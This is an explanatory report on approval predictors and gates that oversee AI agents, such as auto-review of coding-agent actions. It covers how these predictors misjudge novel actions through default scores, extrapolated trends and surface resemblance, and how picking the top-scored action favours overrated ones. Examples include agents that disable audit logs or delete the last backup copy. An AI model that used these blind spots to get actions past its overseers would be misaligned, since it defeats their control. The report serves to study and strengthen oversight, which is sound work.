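# How learned predictors of overseer approval fail on novel actions

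## What is an approval predictor, and when is an action novel to it?

An approval predictor is a model that estimates how an overseer, the person (with or without assistants) whose judgement counts, would rate an action that an AI agent might take. An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and buying things. Whoever deploys an agent usually wants it to stay within limits that a responsible person would accept, but that person can't watch every step, so the agent or the software around it acts on the predictor's estimates. These estimates are based on past ratings, so the predictor has to extrapolate when the agent considers an action unlike anything the overseer rated.

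### The procedure, and why it needs a stand-in

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed in 2014 to build a whole agent on this principle. His essay on Arbital, *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent called Arthur that estimates the rating a human called Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed, whereas a goal-directed agent picks actions for their outcomes. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed program plays the moves that Hugh would think good after long study, so it will miss a brilliant move if Hugh would. Christiano thought this limitation was acceptable, in part because he expected an approval-directed agent to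 fail harmlessly when its designers got something slightly wrong.

Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, and he may not be present when the agent acts. The agent estimates how he would rate an action if he had hours to think, assistants, powerful computers, and perhaps even hindsight.

Asking the overseer each time would not work, because there are too many actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in use inside the company. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 reached beyond the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely, and each of those would otherwise have interrupted a user for permission. A second model reviewed the 720 and refused 7, so a person making the same decisions would have approved about a hundred actions for every refusal. Christiano's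 procedure would require even more ratings, because it needs one for every action the agent considers, including those it never proposes.

### Notation

Write s for the situation and a for an action. A(s,a) is the true approval: the rating the overseer would give to a in s on reflection. Â(s,a) is the predictor's estimate of it. The error is the difference,

e(s,a) = Â(s,a) − A(s,a),

and an error above zero is an optimistic error, since the predictor then rates the action higher than the overseer would. The approval-directed agent chooses

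a* = the action a that maximises Â(s,a).

That formula has no sum over future steps, although in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) an agent normally maximises reward over time. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They define approval so that A(s,a₁) exceeds A(s,a₂) whenever the overseer prefers that the agent take a₁, all things considered. The overseer has already taken the long-term consequences into account, so the agent only needs to maximise approval one step at a time.

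A(s,a) can itself be wrong. An overseer may approve a deletion because she has forgotten what the folder holds, and a perfect predictor would reproduce her mistake. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that the overseer rates accurately. The error e(s,a) doesn't include the overseer's mistakes either, because it measures only how far the predictor differs from the overseer.

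### Where the predictor comes from

The most direct source of approval data is numerical ratings. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had people watch an agent play the Atari game Bowling and score its behaviour as it played. The researchers assumed that each trainer's scores came from a hidden function H(s,a), and they fitted a neural network Ĥ to the scores by minimising the squared error. Because people react with a delay, each score applied only to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The agent always took the action with the highest Ĥ. After fifteen minutes of feedback, it played better than humans.

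With numerical ratings, the agent's choice can depend heavily on how the overseer uses the scale. In Christiano's example, an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If Hugh instead marks a needless detour down only slightly, to 0.995 say, the detour has the higher expected rating, even though the agent's beliefs about the bridge are the same.

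Many people find it easier to compare two options than to score one, and most work on language models has relied on comparisons. A reward model is a network that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and it is by far the most studied kind of approval predictor. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual statistics, which go back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has an unobserved score r(x,y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the scores:

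P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the data can't fix an absolute level. An overseer who finds both options unacceptable still has to pick one, and her choice looks exactly like a choice between two excellent options. A predictor trained only on comparisons can therefore rank actions, but its training data doesn't determine how high a score an action needs for her to approve it.

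Studies disagree on whether ratings or comparisons produce the better predictor. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the best model of each type scored nearly the same on a standard benchmark, 92.7 for ratings and 93.0 for comparisons. A model that used both scored 93.7. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used data in which annotators had both rated and compared the same samples, and found that models trained on ratings did better by a large margin across its pool of models.

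Logs of permission decisions are a third source, and users produce them anyway. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people to decide which personal data an imagined assistant could pass to which tool. They collected 7,563 clear decisions from 181 people, 5,244 to allow and 2,319 to deny. Their predictor is a language model that receives a user's earlier decisions as examples, plus hints from the decisions of similar users. Its accuracy rose with more history, from 66.9% with no past decisions from the user to 77.7% with decisions on one to four queries and 85.1% with everything available.

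Real approval logs are noisier than that. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, and they give some of those approvals little thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The paper warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A predictor that closely fits such a log will learn what tired people click, which differs from the considered rating Christiano had in mind.

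The last route needs no ratings from this overseer. A developer writes the rules and prompts a general language model to apply them. This is close to the easiest case in Christiano's essay, where one asks a question-answering system what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. Christiano was less comfortable with a predictor that learns only from examples, and would not have used one where the stakes were high. Anthropic built its approval model by writing rules, with more than twenty defaults about what to block, and the resulting mode is now the default on four of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

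### Three uses

An approval-directed agent in the strict sense uses the predictor Â to score many candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score, so its choice depends on how Â ranks them. A constant error does no harm because it shifts every score equally.

When a predictor serves as a gate, some other process proposes a single action, and the predictor lets it through if Â(s,a) reaches a threshold. The absolute value of Â then matters, and a constant overestimate can let every action through. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues built an early gate for Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A human watched an agent learn for four and a half hours and blocked every move that would have caused a catastrophe, as the researchers had defined it. The researchers then trained a network called the Blocker on those decisions to take over, since nobody can watch an agent for 100 million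 steps. They set its threshold to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. Saunders and colleagues note that the Blocker's task is harder than an ordinary classifier's, because the agent keeps learning and its proposals drift away from the ones the human saw.

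The third use is in training, where predicted approval serves as the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites Christiano's proposal as a forerunner and trains an agent to maximise the immediate reward of a step plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. That estimate can come from a reward model, from human scores or preferences, or from an AI approver with written principles. It must not depend on what happened after the step, because otherwise the agent can learn to produce results that merely look good. When a predictor supplies the reward, the agent learns the predictor's mistakes and keeps them even if nobody runs the predictor again.

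### When an action is novel

An action is novel to an approval predictor when, in its context, it lies outside the range of situations and actions covered by the overseer's past ratings. Novelty is therefore a property of the pair (s,a), not of the action alone. It is also relative to the ratings, so an action can be novel to the predictor but ordinary to the overseer. Many novel actions are harmless.

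A predictor that works from written rules may have no rated actions, so the nearest equivalent of a novel action is one that the rules don't address.

This definition is imprecise because every action is new in some detail. The command "rm -rf build/" deletes a folder called build. With a space before the slash, it becomes an instruction to delete the whole disk as well. The text of the two commands is nearly identical, but no sane overseer would rate them alike. A script that looks nothing like the first command may do exactly the same job. An action's novelty depends on how much it differs from familiar actions in the respects that would change the overseer's verdict, and there is no ready-made measure of that difference.

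A running example helps distinguish the kinds of novelty. A developer's disk is almost full, and she asks her coding agent to free some space. Over the past months she has approved or rejected several hundred clean-up actions, and those decisions are the training data for a predictor of her approval. She approved deleting build caches and temporary files on her own laptop. She also approved deleting an old backup, as long as another copy existed.

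*A new type of action.* The agent proposes to switch off the machine's audit log, which records who logged in and what they changed, because it takes up a lot of room. None of the rated actions changed a system setting, so the predictor can rely only on loose analogies, such as that this action also frees space, which she usually likes.

An agent can propose a familiar action a in a new context s. Suppose it proposes to delete a build cache, with a command she has approved dozens of times. This time the folder is on a drive that her whole team uses, and colleagues' jobs are reading from it. Deleting it would be a realistic mistake, since Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test one among the causes of dangerous actions by agents.

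An action can be novel because it combines familiar actions or performs one at a new scale. Suppose an agent proposes a single line of commands that deletes the backup on the laptop and then the copy in cloud storage. The overseer has approved each deletion before, but on days when the other copy survived. Together they destroy the data. Anthropic's written rules require its approval model to treat such a chain of commands as one action. A single familiar action can do the same damage at a large enough scale. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which differs from ordinary file deletion only in the amount deleted.

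Context affects real overseers' decisions to varying degrees. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant a permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 67% were less willing when the request did not fit the task. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of their participants either allowed everything or denied everything for entertainment and the smart home, compared with between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel. A predictor can apply the verdict on one entertainment request to the next with little risk, but in finance the verdict depends on the details of the request.

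### Four results of a decision

Once a gate has ruled on an action, there are four possibilities. The table fills them in from the disk example.

| | Predictor passes the action | Predictor blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer would accept it** | Right approval: the agent clears the laptop's build cache | False refusal: the cache stays and the disk remains full |
| **Overseer would reject it** | False approval: both copies of the backup are gone | Right refusal: audit logging stays on |

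If an agent chooses among candidate actions, the one it chooses counts as passed. Even if the overseer would reject every candidate, the agent still takes the one with the highest predicted approval, unless its designers included "do nothing" or "ask" as candidates.

This report uses "false approval" and "false refusal" because "false positive" means different things in different papers. Wu and colleagues count a granted permission as a positive, so their false positives are false approvals, whereas Anthropic counts a block as a positive, so its false positives are false refusals. A low false-positive rate is therefore a good sign for safety in the first paper but for convenience in the second.

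In the full test by Wu and colleagues, the predictor wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had denied (roughly 350) and wrongly denied 14.8% of those they had allowed (roughly 780). Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. Since users allowed 69% of the requests, a predictor that approved everything would be right 69% of the time, slightly more often than theirs was without any history, but it would grant every request that users wanted to deny. The test questions came from the same study and participants as the training questions, and the researchers kept only "always" and "never" answers. The error rates therefore describe clear-cut, fairly familiar requests, and the rates on novel ones could be quite different.

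## What does a learned predictor output on actions unlike its training data?

An overseer's ratings constrain a predictor only on actions similar to the ones she rated. Many functions fit her ratings equally well but disagree on other actions. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine curve. A degree-nine polynomial follows the curve so closely between −π and π that a noisy sample may not distinguish the two, but they diverge between π and 3π. The paper proves that when noise dominates, no test on data from the training range can identify the right function.

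The output on a novel action depends on the network's design, the features it computes, and the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. A predictor may output an average rating, continue a trend, or copy the rating of a similar action. These errors can occur when predicting for a single action, and the agent's choice among several actions adds another.

### Falling back on a constant

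Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often approach one fixed value as its inputs become less like the training data. The value is close to the best prediction that a network could make without seeing the input at all. If y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss, this is

c* = the constant c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

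For squared error, c* is the average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, c* gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. (Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label.)

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets of images and text with three losses, then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The better that classifier did, the closer the original network's outputs generally were to c*.

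Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. The researchers' explanation is that training makes the weights respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When they calculated their networks' output with the signal in a late layer set to zero, the result was close to c*.

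In their theory, which covers a simplified network, the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches c* only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest. In an approval log, borderline requests are probably refused more often than routine ones, which would pull the default output below the overall approval rate.

### Trends that continue

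Other experiments found outputs that keep growing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained simple networks of this kind on various curves. Just outside the training range the predictions became almost perfectly straight lines: a linear fit explained over 99% of their variation. They also proved a version of this for an infinitely wide network with two layers and squared error. Far out in a direction v, a further step of length h changes the output by a fixed amount per unit:

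f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β·h as t grows,

where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. Such a network extrapolates correctly only if the true function is also close to a straight line in that direction. Even then, it needs training data that covers enough directions.

Suppose a predictor for the disk example takes the number of gigabytes freed as a raw input, and the developer has rated clean-ups of up to 50 gigabytes, giving larger ones higher ratings. A network that continues this trend would predict a higher rating for a 5,000-gigabyte clean-up than any she has given. If she had given larger clean-ups lower ratings, the network would predict strong disapproval.

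For classifiers, a continuing trend produces high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number α brings a ReLU classifier's confidence as close to 100% as one likes. Far from the data, each label's score is a linear function of α, so the gap between the highest score and the next keeps widening. With two labels and a gap of αd, the probability of the winner is

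1 / (1 + e^−αd).

If d is 1, the predicted probability of the top label is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. The theorem doesn't determine which label that is, so an approval predictor could assign a probability near 100% to refusal just as easily as to approval.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values in a valid image are bounded. Within the normal range, Hein and colleagues measured lower confidence on strange inputs. Their network for handwritten digits averaged 99.1% confidence on digits and 46.3% on noise. Since there are ten digits, a complete return to the constant would have meant about 10% on noise, so the network returned only partly. Scaling up random noise by a median factor of 1.5, mostly beyond the valid range, was enough to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. On handwritten letters, which look a lot like digits, its confidence was 82.1%.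 A network for photographs of objects stayed at 82.5% even on noise.

### When each pattern applies

These results are compatible because the studies changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and Hein and their colleagues mostly used larger and larger values, while Kang and colleagues kept the values ordinary and changed the patterns. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes both behaviours as substitutes for the rule that the network failed to learn, with the network either extending the last straight piece of its function or outputting a default taken from the data. It calls the default more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a wildly large one.

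The network's design also affects its output on unfamiliar inputs. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that including this step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their tests on small networks, outputs soon levelled off with normalisation but continued the trend at the edge of the data without it. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, and the theorem doesn't determine the value at which the output levels off.

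Most current approval predictors are language models that read a description of the action. Language models contain normalisation steps, and text can't be scaled up the way an image's brightness can. Scores that grow without limit are therefore mainly a concern for predictors that take raw quantities, such as file sizes or payments, as inputs. With text, the main possibilities are that the predictor outputs a default score or scores the action as it would similar ones.

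### What the default is worth

If a predictor does return to the constant, the base rate of approval decides what it does with actions it cannot place. Suppose an overseer approved 97% of the requests in a log, a share not far from what real logs of coding agents show, and a developer trains a predictor on it with cross-entropy. A constant prediction p has an average loss of

−0.97 ln p − 0.03 ln(1 − p),

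which is smallest at p = 0.97. The predictor then gives every unplaceable action a 97% chance of approval, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.9 lets all of them through.

If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, this prediction is 0.97 too high for an action that the overseer would reject and 0.03 too low for one that she would accept. Let q be the share of novel actions that she would accept. The average error is then

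0.97 − q,

so the predictor is optimistic on average unless she would accept at least 97% of novel actions. That seems unlikely, since routine requests make up most of the log and are safer than most. But the optimism comes from the log. If she had approved only 10% of past requests, the average error would be 0.10 − q, and the predictor would refuse many novel actions that she would have accepted.

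A developer can move the constant by giving refusals more weight in training. If each refusal counts w times, the best constant is

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.03w).

The score falls to 0.76 when w is 10 and to 0.5 when w is about 32 (0.97 divided by 0.03). Familiar actions also score lower. With a weight of 32, an action that the overseer approves 95% of the time scores about 0.37, so a gate set at 0.5 blocks it. For a predictor that fits its data perfectly, using this weight with a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as leaving the weights alone and raising the threshold to 0.97.

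Numerical ratings are another way to set the default, because they can reflect how bad a mistake is. Suppose an approved action is rated +1, a refused one −100, and doing nothing 0. If 97% of the training actions were approved and 3% refused, the average rating is 0.97 − 3 = −2.03, so a predictor that falls back on the average rates an unfamiliar action below doing nothing.

Kang and colleagues tested this idea on image recognition with ten classes. Naming the right class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so the average reward for naming any given class was −3.5. As the images became less familiar, a network that predicted these rewards abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two did about equally well on familiar images,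 so a test on those images alone would not have revealed the difference.

Comparison data contain no base rate of approval for a predictor to revert to. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, giving both options the same score produces a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whatever that score is. A predictor that reverted completely to a constant would give all unfamiliar actions the same middling score, below the familiar actions that the overseer tended to prefer and above those she tended to reject. By itself, this favours neither approval nor refusal. Kang and colleagues did not test this loss, so the argument is purely mathematical.

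There is also evidence that reward models don't simply revert, which would make their scores bunch together on unfamiliar material. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that scores varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In one experiment it describes, researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. That is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the scores on unfamiliar inputs evidently still depended on the inputs.

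### Which examples set the default

For a predictor built on a pretrained language model (one already trained on a huge amount of text), the overall approval rate may be the wrong base rate. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (trained further) Meta's language model Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to quiz questions were correct. They sorted the questions into familiar and unfamiliar by how well the model could answer them before fine-tuning. In both versions of the training data, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other.

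On new unfamiliar questions, the first reward model drifted towards predicting "correct" and the other towards "wrong". A network can't learn to judge answers on topics it knows nothing about, but it can lower its loss by learning which verdict such answers usually receive. A similar pattern appeared in a related question-answering experiment. When the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, familiarity made no difference to how often the model gave that answer.

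This could easily happen with an approval log. Suppose the developer in the disk example uses an in-house tool that is absent from the language model's pretraining data, and she has approved every command involving it. The predictor may learn to predict approval for commands it can't interpret, and then pass a dangerous command from another obscure tool. If she had refused half of the commands the model couldn't interpret, the default would be nearer 0.5, even if she had approved 97% of all commands in the log.

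Ordinary training data can produce optimism in this way without anyone intending it. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on short biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, a stronger model than Llama 2. Some of these contained correct facts that Llama 2 couldn't check, so the reward model learned to give high scores to claims it couldn't verify. It then greatly overestimated the quality of text on unfamiliar subjects. Another reward model was trained on Llama 2's own texts, which were mostly wrong when they went beyond what Llama 2 knew, and it did not overestimate quality.

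"Unfamiliar" here means outside the language model's knowledge, not outside the overseer's ratings. The overseer may never have rated an action that deletes the only copy of a backup, but a language model has been trained on plenty of text about doing that.

### Scoring by resemblance

Most novel actions resemble something in the training data, and the predictor's score depends on what they resemble. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how this happens in a common type of reward model. The language model turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers h(a), called a representation, and a final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the overseer prefers a⁺ to a⁻. If only the final layer learns, one training step on this comparison changes the score of a new action a by

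(a positive number) × ⟨h(a), h(a⁺) − h(a⁻)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. A training step therefore raises the new action's score if its representation is more like the preferred action's than the rejected action's, and lowers it if the reverse is true. Over all training steps, the final score is a starting value plus the new action's resemblance to every preferred action, minus its resemblance to every rejected one.

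This formula also helps explain the return to a constant. If an action resembles nothing in the training data, all the terms are small and the output stays close to the starting value. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes trained networks similarly, saying that unfamiliar inputs receive "weak or ambiguous corrections". An action that strongly resembles an approved one receives a large upward correction, even if the resemblance is irrelevant to approval.

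Whether a new action counts as similar to the training data depends on how the predictor computes its score. Razin and colleagues compared the explicit reward model above with an implicit one, which uses the same language model but computes the score from the probabilities of individual words. They trained both to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement over a few expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit model ranked every pair correctly. The implicit model was right about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing, because raising the score of one sentence had lowered the scores of its paraphrases. Explicit models had no such advantage when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

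Even with a good representation, a predictor can't learn from the ratings which of two rules is right if both fit every rating. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a set of photographs shows camels only in deserts, so a network may learn to rely on the sand. Similarly, every time the developer approved deleting a backup, another copy survived. Those approvals fit both "old backups may be deleted" and "redundant data may be deleted", which disagree only when the backup is the last copy.

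A superficial resemblance can also make a very strange input look meaningful. One of Kang and Setlur's networks estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but adding speckled noise raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

### Which features carry over

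Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied which features reward models carry from one kind of data to another. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Every test item contained one response that follows an instruction well and one that follows it badly, so guessing would be right half the time. Their main model was Meta's LLaMA-30B.

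Some shifts were simply large, such as from Python programming to American history, and the reward models handled these surprisingly well. The one trained on programming was right on 84% of the history questions, which is 87% of the accuracy that training on history itself achieves. For a shift from normal Python to a version with altered syntax, the equivalent figure was 96%.

Clymer and colleagues used other shifts to test for particular mistakes, and the model did much worse on these. After training on ordinary instructions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Its average accuracy over all the shifts was 66%, but on 70% of the examples its choices matched those of a rule that ignores the instruction and picks whichever response is more probable as text.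 The researchers conclude that the model had learned to recognise features that usually accompany following instructions, such as sounding like a helpful person on the internet.

The reason is less clear. The model might have learned to prefer probable text because that worked in training. In that case, the preference should have been strongest where the training data rewarded it most, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers suggest instead that the model learns features more readily in training if they are common in the pretraining text, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

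Larger models did better on the distant shifts, but on average no better on the probing ones. Clymer and colleagues also tried seven training methods on the 15 hardest shifts, and the best of them was near or below chance on six. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters and is far weaker than 2026 models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The contrast between the two kinds of shift still matters for testing approval predictors. Good results on a distant subject don't show that a predictor has learned what the overseer cares about, because the features it relies on may also work there.

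### What pretraining adds

A network trained from scratch on several hundred clean-up decisions would have little basis for predicting approval when the agent proposes to switch off the audit log. A pretrained language model's training text includes discussion of audit logs, the administrators who need them and the intruders who disable them. Because the model has already learned concepts such as deletion, consent and secrecy, fewer actions are wholly unfamiliar to it, but it still has to learn from the ratings how those concepts relate to approval.

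In the formula for resemblance, any part of h(a) that is at right angles to all the differences between preferred and rejected actions adds nothing to the score beyond its random starting value. Liu and colleagues make the corresponding statistical point that comparisons identify only the directions in the representation that affect differences in reward. If none of the developer's decisions involved security, the danger of disabling the audit log may not affect the predictor's score, even if the language model represents that danger well. The score then depends mostly on the space that the command frees, and it is likely to be high. If the developer had once refused to let the agent turn off the firewall, that refusal could lower the score of the audit-log command, even though the two commands share no words.

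Resemblance can also make the predictor too strict. Suppose the overseer has refused several times to let the agent delete log files, and the agent now proposes to compress them, which she would accept. A predictor that has linked log files with refusal may block the compression. Whether the predictor overestimates or underestimates approval of a novel action therefore depends on the loss, the approval rate among the examples that set the default, and which rated actions the new one resembles in the predictor's features.

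## Why does picking the highest-rated action favour overrated ones?

An action can get the highest predicted approval because the overseer would like it or because the predictor overrates it. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action therefore picks overrated actions more often than one that chooses at random. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions, and the same mathematics applies to predicted approval. Managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value get, on average, less value than estimated.

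### Deriving the effect

Keep the situation fixed, so that Â(a) = A(a) + e(a). Assume that the error averages zero for every action: if a developer trained the predictor many times on fresh ratings, its overestimates and underestimates of any given action would cancel out. Let a* be the action with the highest score and a° the one that the overseer would really rate highest. Then

E[Â(a*)] ≥ E[Â(a°)] = A(a°) ≥ E[A(a*)],

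where E is the average over those repeated trainings. The first step holds because a* always has the top score, the second because the score of any fixed action is right on average, and the third because no action is truly better than a°. Comparing the two ends gives

E[e(a*)] ≥ 0,

so the average error on the chosen action can't be negative. It is above zero if the agent ever picks an action worse than a°. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

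The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. If N actions are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the predictor overrates the chosen action by σκ_N on average, where κ_N is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. κ_N is 0.85 for three actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It keeps growing with N, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the upper bound √(2 ln N).

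The effect is weaker when the actions differ a lot in true value, because errors then seldom change which one is rated highest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. When the true values are equal, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When they are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

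Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this mathematics on language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. They compared the improvement on that set with the improvement on 600 other questions. With 16 selection questions, the versions accepted in the first round looked 9.1 percentage points better than they were, and the theory predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they looked 3.2 points better, and the theory predicted 3.8. The predictions were close on average but sometimes several points off for individual models and tasks.

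Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing an action with an inflated score can still be sensible, and that the mistake is to believe the score. If every action's score is equally unreliable, the top-scoring action is usually still the best bet. The choice itself gets worse when some scores are much less reliable than others, as they are when an agent compares familiar actions with novel ones.

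### A worked example

Suppose the agent with the full disk can clear a build cache, a familiar action that the predictor correctly scores at 0.80. It also considers a number of novel actions. The overseer would rate each of them 0.30, but their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. (The scores are ratings without an upper limit, so they can exceed 1.)

A novel action outscores the familiar one only if its error is above 0.50, which is two standard deviations. The probability of that is 2.3%. With N novel candidates, the probability that at least one of them wins is

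1 − 0.977^N.

| Novel actions considered | Chance that one beats the familiar action | Average score of the best novel action | Average score of the chosen action | Average true approval of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.30 |

Searching more candidates raises the chosen action's predicted rating but lowers its true approval. With 100 novel candidates, the agent expects a rating of 0.93 on average but would get 0.35. The agent would do better to clear the cache without searching.

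Assuming that errors average zero can understate or overstate the risk, because the predictor's default output on novel actions may be too high or too low. If the predictor underrates novel actions by 0.20 on average, the probability that one of 100 gets the highest rating falls to 23%, but it rises to 92% with 1,000 candidates. If the predictor overrates them by 0.20, the probability is 71% with only ten candidates.

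The chance also depends on how independent the errors are. Similar actions tend to get similar errors, and if all novel actions share one error, considering more of them makes no difference and the chance stays at 2.3%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance with 100 candidates is about 38%, compared with 90% when the errors are independent. Searching through a hundred variations on one idea is therefore less dangerous than searching through a hundred different ideas, unless the predictor overrates the idea itself.

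### When the scores are already corrected

Selection produces no bias if every score is a correct Bayesian posterior mean, which is the average true approval of the action given all the information behind the scores. Call that information I. If Â(a) = E[A(a) | I] for every action, then I also determines which action a* comes first, so

E[A(a*) | I] = Â(a*).

The chosen action then deserves its score on average, however many alternatives the agent has compared.

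Smith and Winkler's remedy is to turn raw estimates into posterior means before choosing. One starts with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, and combines it with the estimate using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true approval of novel actions is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ. The corrected score is

m + w(Â − m), where w = s² / (s² + σ²).

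This shrinks each score towards m, and shrinks it most when the errors are large compared with the real differences. In the worked example every novel action merits exactly 0.30, so s and w are both zero and each novel score shrinks to 0.30. The familiar action has no error and keeps its 0.80, so the agent clears the cache however many alternatives it considers. Even if the scores that novel actions merit had a standard deviation of 0.25, w would be one half, and a raw score of 0.93 would still shrink to 0.615.

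The correction changes the choice only because it treats the two kinds of action differently. Shrinking every score towards the same value by the same factor would leave the order unchanged. A reader's comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. All nine actually hold 45, so anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

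Other readers of the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. This is a serious problem for novel actions, because m, s and σ all describe actions the overseer hasn't rated. If the developer takes m from the log of familiar actions and sets it at 0.70, with w still at one half, the score of 0.93 shrinks only to 0.815 and the novel action still ranks highest. If m is right but the developer sets s at 0.5, w rises to 0.8 and the corrected score is 0.804, which also ranks the novel action highest.

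The correction is largely built in for familiar actions, because a network trained with squared error on plenty of relevant data ends up close to the posterior mean, but such data are missing for a novel action.

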